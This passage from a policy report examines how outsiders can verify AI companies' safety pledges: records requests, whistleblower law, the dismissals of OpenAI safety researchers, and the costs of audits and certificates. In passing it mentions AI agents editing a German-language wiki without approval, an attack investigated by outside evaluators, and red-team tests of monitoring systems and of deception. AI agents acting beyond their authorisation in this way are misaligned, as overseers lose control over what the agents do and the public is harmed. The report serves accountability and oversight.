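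Narrow requests can still be worthwhile. Federal agencies must release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If a requester sues, courts often make the agency list each document it withheld and explain why. A request for the blank reporting form, the agency's instructions to companies or the number of reports it received is much more likely to succeed than a request for the reports themselves. The form and instructions would show what the agency asks companies to report. The coalition that wanted the federal framework could have requested its definitions and timetable this way, though some of them would be withheld as classified.

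The easiest way around the exemptions is to ask the company. SB 53 keeps the state from having to release a filing, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing its own. A campaign can ask for three things:

- **A public copy of each filing**, published within a fixed number of days. The company can remove sensitive passages, but it should leave the date, the period and models covered, and the legal provision under which it filed.
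- **A list of what it withheld**, with the subject of each missing passage and the reason for removing it. SB 53 already requires a company to describe the character of any redactions in the documents it must publish, and to justify them, so this extends an existing duty to the private filings.
- **Written consent for the regulator to confirm receipt.** The regulator could then tell anyone who asks whether the company filed, on what date, and whether the public copy matches the original apart from the listed cuts.

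Agreeing to the third request would do almost no harm to a company that has filed honestly, so a refusal would be some evidence that it has not. Even with the company's consent, the regulator may decline to answer because it wants to keep an investigation quiet. The company should therefore also publish the acknowledgement it received when it filed. If the regulator sent none, the company can publish when and how it sent the filing, which an official could later contradict.

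A regulator's confirmation that it received a filing would not show that anyone had read it, so a campaign should also ask how many filings the regulator received in the past year, how many led to further questions, and how many staff review them. The answers would not identify any company, so confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold them.

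## Protected whistleblowers

A regulator can receive every filing on time without learning that a manager softened one before it went out. A protected channel is meant to let employees who saw the earlier draft report the change without risking their jobs.

### What staff know

A system card that lists 40 tests won't show that a manager cancelled a 41st because the early results looked bad, but the engineer who was due to run it can tell readers. Staff may also know that a warning was removed between drafts of a report, when an auditor may see only the last draft, or that the company has kept a breach quiet. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about their agents' edits to the German-language wiki for weeks before outside researchers made them public.

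Employees can be wrong, too. An engineer may report a skipped test without knowing that another team ran it, and someone with a grievance may mistake an ordinary delay for a cover-up. A whistleblower's report is most useful when it includes details others can check, such as the name of the test, the date and the person who cancelled it. An auditor might never notice a missing test among thousands of records, but could confirm it quickly once told where to look.

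### From the first complaint to the press

A true complaint can take a long time to have any effect, as happened at the blood-testing company Theranos. In 2014 Tyler Shultz, a young employee, emailed the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, about failed quality checks. Her deputy sent a scathing reply, and Shultz resigned. He also told his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the company's board, but his grandfather believed Holmes. Tyler Shultz later talked to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. In September 2015, about 17 months after his email, his former colleague Erika Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, and its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger.

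Suppose an engineer in California finds that her company released a model without running a hacking test it had promised in its safety framework. She would probably tell her manager first. If the manager says the test was unnecessary, the complaint may end there.

She could then use the company's anonymous channel. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, which reproduces California's law, a large developer must provide one and send the person who reported a monthly update. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. But anonymity is weak protection if only three people knew about the test. A report that just misses one quarterly update could also wait almost three months for the next, and the directors might then only ask the executives who released the model for an explanation.

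She could next contact the state attorney general's hotline. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. Even if he investigates, she may hear nothing for months, because investigations are usually confidential.

An outside evaluator could look for the test in the logs if its contract gives it access and lets it publish what it finds. A reporter doesn't need the company's permission to publish, but will want documents or a second source. An engineer who hands over documents has probably broken her confidentiality agreement, so this last stage is the riskiest for her.

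### Who is protected in California

California already barred employers from punishing staff for reporting violations of the law. SB 53 extends this protection to warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection also depends on whom the employee tells.

| Recipient | Any employee reports a violation of the law | A covered employee warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
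|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority over the employee | Protected | Protected |
| Attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Protected, as a government agency | Not on the list |
| Outside evaluator or campaign group | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Press | Not on the list | Not on the list |

The Office of Emergency Services is missing from the last column, which is odd because it receives companies' own incident reports. Evaluators are also missing, which is more serious because they are often the outsiders best able to understand a technical warning.

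SB 53 is also unclear about which employees it protects. LawAI thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety, but a court could read it more narrowly. Before she speaks, an engineer has to guess whether she is covered and whether the danger reaches the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Under New York's general whistleblower law, significant danger to one person can be enough.

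SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often use both to attack their models before release. Legislators removed contractors' protection from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. "Illusion" is fair for contractors but too strong for employees, who gained a lot of protection.

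An employee who sues must first show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to her report. She can also ask for a temporary court order, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

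The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in about every six seconds. The threat of a lawsuit matters far more. A covered employee can use the anonymous channel if she reports in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe the report. If the company identifies the sender of a sincere but poorly supported report, the sender may have no claim under SB 53.

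### Europe's wider protection

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who could suffer because of a report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. People may also report directly to the authorities. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger.

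The directive applies only to breaches of EU law in certain fields, and has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the act. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer the office's questions without giving their names.

An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but it would probably not protect her job. California law governs her employment, and it is unclear whether a foreign regulator counts as a "government agency" under that law.

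### When a broken promise breaks no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because those protections deal with lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. Their confidentiality agreements also barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the company.

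One of the 13, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given up his right to keep almost $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little help.

The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They accepted that staff should use this process first once it existed, but wanted to remain free to tell the public until then. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, and that unauthorised disclosures could help hostile countries. The risk of helping hostile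 countries is a reasonable objection to publishing technical details, but not to disclosing that the company skipped a test.

SB 53 has since closed part of the gap by protecting any employee in California who reports to the state that a large developer has breached its published framework. Other pledges remain outside the law. Sam Altman, for example, promised in September 2026 to give evaluators employee-like access. If OpenAI doesn't do so, an employee who complains to the attorney general may have no violation to report. She would have a stronger case if the company falsely said it had kept the promise, because that could be deceptive advertising. A breach of the accord that OpenAI signed later that month may also not be a reportable violation.

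The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect more warnings. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken, and has no threshold of 50 deaths. According to the unofficial summary at congress.wiki, a worker could complain to the Department of Labor and sue if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and workers could not waive these rights by contract.

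The bill is not law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of a vote. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Grassley, a Republican, will no longer set the agenda of the Judiciary Committee. The bill's Democratic sponsors could take it up instead.

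### What companies promise their staff

Company policies can cover complaints that the law does not. In 2024 OpenAI published a policy that explains how employees can raise concerns and forbids retaliation against them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same year, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a separate route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

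These promises go further than SB 53 in one respect, because an employee can report a breach of a company rule without working out whether it is illegal. But the company investigates the complaint, decides whether it punished anyone unfairly, and can rewrite the policy. An employee who loses cannot appeal to an outside body unless the facts also support a legal claim.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

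On 1 October 2026, two days after signing the White House accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped organise a petition by AI company staff for a slower pace of development.

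OpenAI said the three fired safety researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the matter a breach of trust but gave no specifics.

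The researchers called these reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it did not specify which messages. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing its intellectual property, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sending it out.

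Wang's case is different because OpenAI told her it was about an executive's email. She had needed access to that inbox for work and says she could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), she says she opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral source.

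Neither side has published the messages or policies in question, so outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence against it, since employers rarely describe a former employee's misconduct in public, even when they have a good case. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that there may be legal and ethical reasons for the silence, though he and most outside commentators he follows are inclined to believe the researchers. OpenAI could avoid the problem by giving the three researchers its reasons in writing and letting them decide whether to publish. Balesni has publicly invited it to write to them.

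Other cases at OpenAI have been just as hard to judge. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the real reason was a memo he sent the board about weak security, but the company denies that this was why. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

None of the three researchers is known to have sued. We can infer little from this after two months, because workers in California generally have a year to complain to the state's labour commissioner and longer to go to court. California's November suit against OpenAI is about the Hugging Face attack, though it quotes a warning from current and former employees about losing control of AI.

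A suit would also be difficult, even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak purely for talking to METR, because California's whistleblower laws don't list evaluators among the protected recipients of disclosures. The researchers would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI punished them for warning officials or its own managers.

Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Nobody has measured whether employees now say less to evaluators, and METR declined to comment. But the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking even if they were justified, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups. The November agreements partly do this for one evaluator, Apollo, mostly by restricting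 whom it can talk to and what it can publish.

### How much whistleblowers find

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, more than the press or industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job.

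These percentages leave out frauds that nobody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three researchers, estimates that only about a third of frauds are discovered in normal times. It compares the frauds found at former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with those found at other companies. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, and many people had reason to look hard at their accounts.

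The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report, based on a survey of its members, covers 1,921 fraud cases in 138 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, more than three times as many as the next most common method, and just over half of the tips came from employees. The examiners chose which cases to describe, and most involved staff who defrauded their employer by stealing money or taking bribes. Companies want to hear about such cases, but they may be much less keen to hear that their own executives broke a safety pledge.

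Money also encourages people to speak. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. These rewards are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

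Two later studies have stronger designs. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when court rulings made rewards under the act more attractive, people filed more suits and the government joined a larger share of them, which is evidence against the worry that rewards mainly attract worthless claims. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) studied the rewards for securities tips that Congress introduced in 2010. It found that fraud fell by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to this kind of reward, relative to companies that already faced a similar state law. Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill offers rewards, so an AI company employee could get one for reporting a broken safety pledge only if the case also fell under a law that does, for instance because the company misled investors.

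Internal hotlines seem to help as well. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million reports from a hotline provider's records of listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the system more had fewer lawsuits later and paid less in settlements and fines. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented trouble, because staff at well-run companies may be more willing to use a hotline. It does suggest that a large number of reports is no reason to think badly of a company.

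### When silence is evidence

Companies sometimes point out that no employee has accused them of breaking a pledge. How much this should reassure outsiders depends on how likely staff would be to speak up. In an invented example, 60 of 100 companies kept their pledge, and 2% of those 60 face a mistaken public accusation from staff. The table shows how confident a reader should be that a company kept its pledge.

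| Share of broken pledges that staff leave unreported | Confidence after silence | Confidence after an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 23% |
| 67% | 69% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 94% | 3% |

If 90% of broken pledges go unreported, a lack of reports hardly changes the reader's original 60% confidence. The second row uses the estimate that two thirds of corporate frauds stay hidden. This is only a rough guide, since nobody knows the figure for safety pledges.

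A company that keeps its pledges is worse off when its staff are afraid to speak up, because their silence is then only weak evidence that it kept them. Suppose five people know about each broken pledge and each has a 20% chance of speaking up. At least one of them will do so in about 67% of cases, so silence should raise a reader's confidence in the company from 60% to 82%. If a controversial dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, someone speaks up in only 23% of cases, and silence raises confidence to just 66%.

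All this assumes that the public would hear about an accusation. If staff report only through a confidential hotline, outsiders can't tell whether it has received no reports or many.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders such as campaigners can start by asking for blank copies of a company's confidentiality agreement, severance agreement and rules for employees' shares. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent protected reports, but a company can still bar staff from talking to evaluators or the press. A good contract would name the evaluators whom staff may talk to freely and guarantee that employees keep their vested shares whatever they say about safety.

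The company's lawyers have a duty to the company, so they should not be the first to receive hotline complaints. An independent director or an outside ombudsman with a fixed term would be a better recipient, provided they can open an investigation without asking an executive. The company should publish the recipient's name, who pays them and who can remove them.

A company can easily publish how many reports it receives without identifying anyone. According to the hotline provider NAVEX, the median company receives about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees, on all subjects. A company with 5,000 staff would expect about 75, most of them about ordinary workplace problems. If it received three, its staff probably don't know about the channel or don't trust it. The company should say how many reports concerned safety pledges, how many it upheld, how long it took to handle them, and how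 many of the people who made them left within a year.

Staff surveys can show how often breaches go unreported. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI lists anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns among the signs of a healthy attitude to risk. An outside firm should run the survey and publish the questions and response rate. The most useful question is whether employees saw the company break a safety pledge in the past year and whether they reported it. If 30 people said they saw a breach and six of them said they reported it, readers would know that one in five of those witnesses spoke up.

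## What each kind of proof costs companies and campaigners

A large AI company could probably run all five kinds of proof for about $6 million a year. A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in that much in roughly an hour. The total is an estimate, because companies and evaluators publish few prices. It assumes that a company engineer or lawyer costs $500 an hour, or $1 million a year, including pay in shares.

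The rate for evaluators is based on the budget of AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded. AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, and had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The $13 million budget works out at about $464,000 per person per year. AVERI does not conduct audits itself, so an evaluator with large computing bills may cost more.

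### What a large company would pay

The table covers one year. Figures are assumed unless marked as sourced.

| Proof | Money | Company staff time | Delay | Secrets exposed | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation, every quarter | $80,000 | 160 hours | None | Only what the company prints | Deception claims against the company |
| Officer's certificate, every quarter | $950,000, of which $550,000 is the salary OpenAI advertised (sourced) | 800 hours, plus the officer | Days, if the officer must sign before a release | Almost none | Deception claims, and personal liability where a law provides for it |
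| Audit by six embedded evaluators | $4.3 million, using AVERI's budget | 3,000 hours | None for past conduct; days or weeks before a release | Potentially the most | Findings can become evidence in court |
| Filings, every quarter | $200,000 | 400 hours | Usually none | Regulators see them, the public mostly doesn't | Penalties for false or missing filings |
| Protected channel with an outside ombudsman | $450,000 | 400 hours | None | Whatever staff report | Retaliation suits |

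The audit accounts for most of the total, and its cost depends heavily on its size. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. At the rates above, that would cost about $27,000 for the evaluator's time and $15,000 for the time of the Anthropic staff who helped. Apollo had six people at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, which would cost about $930,000 for the evaluators' time and $500,000 for OpenAI's.

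These sums assume that each full-time evaluator takes up a quarter of an engineer's time. No company has published the real figure. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support", but gave no hours. Engineers have to set up access permissions, keep a working copy of the model available while they change the systems around it, and explain the logs. The work grows when several groups test at once. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of GPT-5 that the company coordinated on long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other subjects.

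### What official estimates leave out

The best record of what proof costs comes from financial reporting, which also shows how badly officials can misjudge that cost. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on internal controls would cost the average company $91,000 a year, not counting the outside auditor's fee. A 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million, including that fee. The 217 companies surveyed were larger than most, with average sales of about $5 billion, but the gap is too wide for size and auditors' fees to explain all of it.

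In a 2009 study, the Commission found that after it simplified the rules, the average cost for companies whose auditors had to check their controls fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2025 that a company's audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year its auditor first had to check its controls. An AI company that already has an auditor for its accounts can't add a safety audit this cheaply, because accountants don't normally examine model tests.

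Security certificates cost less because assessors check a fixed list of requirements. The US Department of Defense estimated in 2024 that an outside assessment for contractors who handle sensitive information would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. These figures exclude the security measures themselves. Private certificates such as SOC 2 have no official price, and online quotes come mostly from companies that sell help getting them.

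There are few estimates of what AI laws cost companies. California's legislative analysts estimate what a bill will cost the state, and neither California nor New York appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act will cost developers. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so they have no market price yet.

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a "high-risk" system worth €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, so these figures don't cover a frontier developer's costs. In 2018 the Commission estimated that a whistleblower channel would cost a medium-sized company about €1,400 to set up and €1,050 a year to run. Such a channel is much simpler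 than the ombudsman in the table.

### Delay can cost more than the audit

If a new model would raise a company's annual sales of $50 billion by 5%, each week of delay would cost about $48 million in sales, eight times the annual cost of all five kinds of proof. The 5% is an assumption, and some customers would buy later, but a company still has good reason to resist any check that delays a release, even if the check itself is cheap.

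This pressure falls on the evaluators. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They also said they often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. A company could relieve some of the pressure at almost no cost by giving evaluators more computing capacity, so that they can finish more tests in the same time.

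Checks on past conduct needn't delay a model's release. An auditor can establish in November whether a company ran a promised test in September. But by then the public has been using the model for two months, so a campaign that wants to stop a dangerous model has to ask for a check before release, which can delay the launch.

### Secrets on both sides

Companies worry that evaluators will leak their research, but evaluators also have secrets to protect. Evaluators normally send their test questions to the developer's own servers. If the developer looks at the questions, it can train its next model on them, and a high score would then mean very little. Some questions are also expensive to replace. Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test built on serious software flaws that nobody had published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000,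 and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws (an assumed number) would cost $1 million to $2 million.

MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot by AVERI and Google, in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google couldn't see, while Google kept its own assets hidden from AVERI. The method relied on hardware that can confirm which software it is running, and on limited redactions in the code. Readers still have to trust Google for part of the process. The pilot's price doesn't seem to be public, but the method should get cheaper if other evaluators can reuse the software.

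Protecting a company's secrets also costs evaluators money. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models animal codenames and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see a model's answers. It trains new staff with mock questioning and pays for outside security tests at least once a year. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of its controls on one date. A Type II certificate would also cover whether the controls worked over a period.

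These measures did not prevent the theft of a METR access key in March 2026. According to METR (2026), a researcher had put an app on the public internet with a fault that silently switched off its login. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of computing on public models. The developer had given METR the credits free, so there was no bill to alert anyone and no spending limit on the key. METR has since hired a security lead, bought more help from its security consultants and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. It gives no budget for this, but two such employees would cost about $930,000 a year at AVERI's rate. A group with five staff couldn't afford that, which is one reason few small groups can do sensitive work.

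### The price of a signature

The expected cost of a statement that may be false is the chance that it is false, times the chance that someone proves it, times the resulting loss. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its certificate is wrong and a 20% chance that California would prove it. With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the expected fine is $10,000. Legal fees, lost customers and investor lawsuits could cost far more.

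The software company SolarWinds had signed no certificate, but it had described its security practices on its website. After Russian hackers used its software to break into American government agencies, it paid $26 million in 2022 to settle with shareholders. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, partly over the web page. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 but let the claims about the page continue, and the Commission dropped them in November 2025. Brown was never found liable, but he spent two years as a defendant.

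Audits carry legal risk too, since a written finding that executives ignored can help a plaintiff in court. But Kahn suggests that shareholders could also sue an AI company for selling shares to the public without hiring safety auditors, if a safety failure then lowers the share price. A company can also reduce the risk of a false certificate by paying for better checks before anyone signs.

### The evaluators' budgets

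METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing that year, roughly 500 times METR's contributions. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

The evaluators have grown quickly since. In October 2024, donors committed about $38 million to a joint project on dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). A year later, METR wrote that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. In August 2026 it reported $71 million in commitments, almost five times that amount. However, donors often spread such commitments over several years. Assuming these cover three years, METR would have about $24 million a year, enough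 for 51 people at AVERI's rate.

That is still small beside the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation. It may also be hard to spend well. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own association, acknowledged that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and AI companies can offer qualified people much higher pay. Many evaluators are also small, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls the field's funding "brittle and unsustainable".

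Staff shortages show in the size of investigations. According to the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. That is at most 18 person-days on site, or about $33,000 of labour at AVERI's rate, for one of the most serious AI incidents so far. The investigators also worked off site, but they limited the investigation mainly to one week in July and excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. More money alone would not have solved this, because OpenAI controlled access.

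### What campaigners would pay

A campaign pays to read what the audit or the officer produces and to deal with the consequences of challenging it, but not for the audit or the officer. All amounts and times in the next table are assumptions and cover one company for one year. The hourly rates are $50 for campaign staff, $300 for a technical expert and $500 for a lawyer.

| Proof | Money | Time | Delay | Secrets exposed | Legal risk |
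|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | $1,500 | 30 staff hours | Days | None | Defamation, if the campaign wrongly alleges a breach |
| Officer's certificate | $500 | 10 staff hours | Up to three months until the next one | None | Defamation, including by the officer |
| Audit | $4,000 | 20 staff hours and 10 expert hours | Months until the report | None, unless the campaign agrees to read confidential material | Breach of any confidentiality agreement |
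| Filings | $500 | 10 staff hours | Weeks or months for a records request | The request may become public | The cost of suing if the agency refuses |
| Protected channel | $5,500 | 10 staff hours and 10 lawyer hours | Unpredictable | Names of employees who make contact | Subpoenas, and claims over trade secrets |

The total is $12,000 a year per company, so a campaign that followed all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments would need about $192,000 a year. That is more than many small groups can spend on one project.

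Document checking is the easiest cost to reduce. The study of those 16 companies by Wang and colleagues required 480 scores. At an assumed hour each, one person would need 12 weeks of full-time work. The study had a second person score everything, which doubles the work to 960 hours and the cost to $48,000. A campaign focused on one company needs only 30 scores, and one focused on a single promise needs 16. Either can use some of the time saved to have a second person check the scores, since a mistaken accusation could harm it far more than the extra hours of work.

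### Subpoenas to critics

Criticising an AI company can be expensive for campaigners. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed non-profit groups that had criticised its plans to restructure. Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI subpoenaed more critics than the public had known, including the San Francisco Foundation, and failed to find the links to Musk it was looking for.

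OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project and Encode, both of which later challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Encode's Nathan Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the subpoenas "an attempt to bully nonprofit critics". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended them. He noted that Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case and said OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics. A company can reasonably ask whether a rival is funding a campaign against it, but that doesn't explain a demand for a campaigner's conversations with students. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said the subpoena to Encode "doesn't seem great".

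The groups have not published their legal bills. If a lawyer spends 40 hours on a subpoena at $500 an hour, the cost is $20,000, almost enough to pay for scoring all 16 companies once. A subpoena can also frighten away employees who might have talked to the group. Federal court rules require lawyers to avoid unduly burdening people outside a case, and a judge can narrow a subpoena, but someone has to pay a lawyer to request that. A campaign can lower the cost by deciding in advance how long it keeps messages and whether it needs to know its sources' names. It can't delete relevant messages once it has received a subpoena or has reason to expect one.

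### Proof instead of substance

Campaigners have limited bargaining power, so they may have to accept a weaker pledge to get better proof. In a hypothetical example, a pledge would do 10 units of good if kept, and the company has a 50% chance of keeping it, so the pledge's expected value is 5 units. An audit would raise the chance to 80%, but the company will accept one only with weaker wording, which would do 7 units of good if kept. The audited pledge has an expected value of 5.6 units, so the trade is worthwhile. If the weaker wording would do less than 6.25 units of good, the campaigners would do better to keep the stronger pledge without an audit.

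By the same calculation, proof adds little to a promise the company would probably keep anyway. If a company has a 90% chance of keeping a cheap and popular promise without an audit, even a perfect audit could add only a ninth to the promise's value. Campaigners should save their bargaining power for promises that cost the company money to keep, such as delaying a release.

Endorsing weak proof can do more harm than failing to get any. Suppose 60 of 100 companies keep their pledge, and a certificate goes to 90% of those and 70% of the rest. Then 28 of the 82 certified companies have broken their pledge. If a campaign praises the certificate as though it were the audit in the earlier example, its supporters will be about 87% confident that a certified company keeps its pledge, when they should be 66% confident. The campaign will also find it harder to criticise certified companies later.

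Greenpeace had this difficulty with the Forest Stewardship Council, whose label tells shoppers that wood comes from well-managed forests. Greenpeace helped found the council in 1993, but Greenpeace International let its membership lapse in 2018, complaining that standards varied too much between regions. By then, shoppers had seen the label for many years with an environmental group behind it. A campaign can limit the damage by welcoming a certificate as a step forward and saying in the same statement what it doesn't check.

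### Does costly proof favour the largest companies?

Smaller companies pay proportionally more for proof. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of sales, while those worth over $1 billion paid $0.13. Expensive rules can also help large companies gain market share. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and the market among the remaining suppliers became 17% more concentrated. An AI company with a large compliance staff might therefore welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

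The usual answer is to scale duties with company size, as SB 53 does by placing its heaviest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in sales. Voluntary proof can be scaled too. A developer with $20 million in sales could publish one checked statement, have its chief executive sign a certificate after 100 hours of checks, admit one evaluator for three weeks and run a simple hotline. At the rates above, this would cost about $115,000, or 0.6% of sales. That is affordable, but nearly 50 times the share of sales that the $50 billion company would pay for the full set.

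Scaling checks to company size has its own problems. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some American companies invested less and paid out more cash to stay under the size limit for the Sarbanes-Oxley check. A company with low sales could also build a dangerous model, so the computing power used in training is a better measure than sales of who needs checking. California's vetoed 2024 bill SB 1047 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million. A developer that can spend this much on one model can afford $115,000 to show that it kept its promises about that model.

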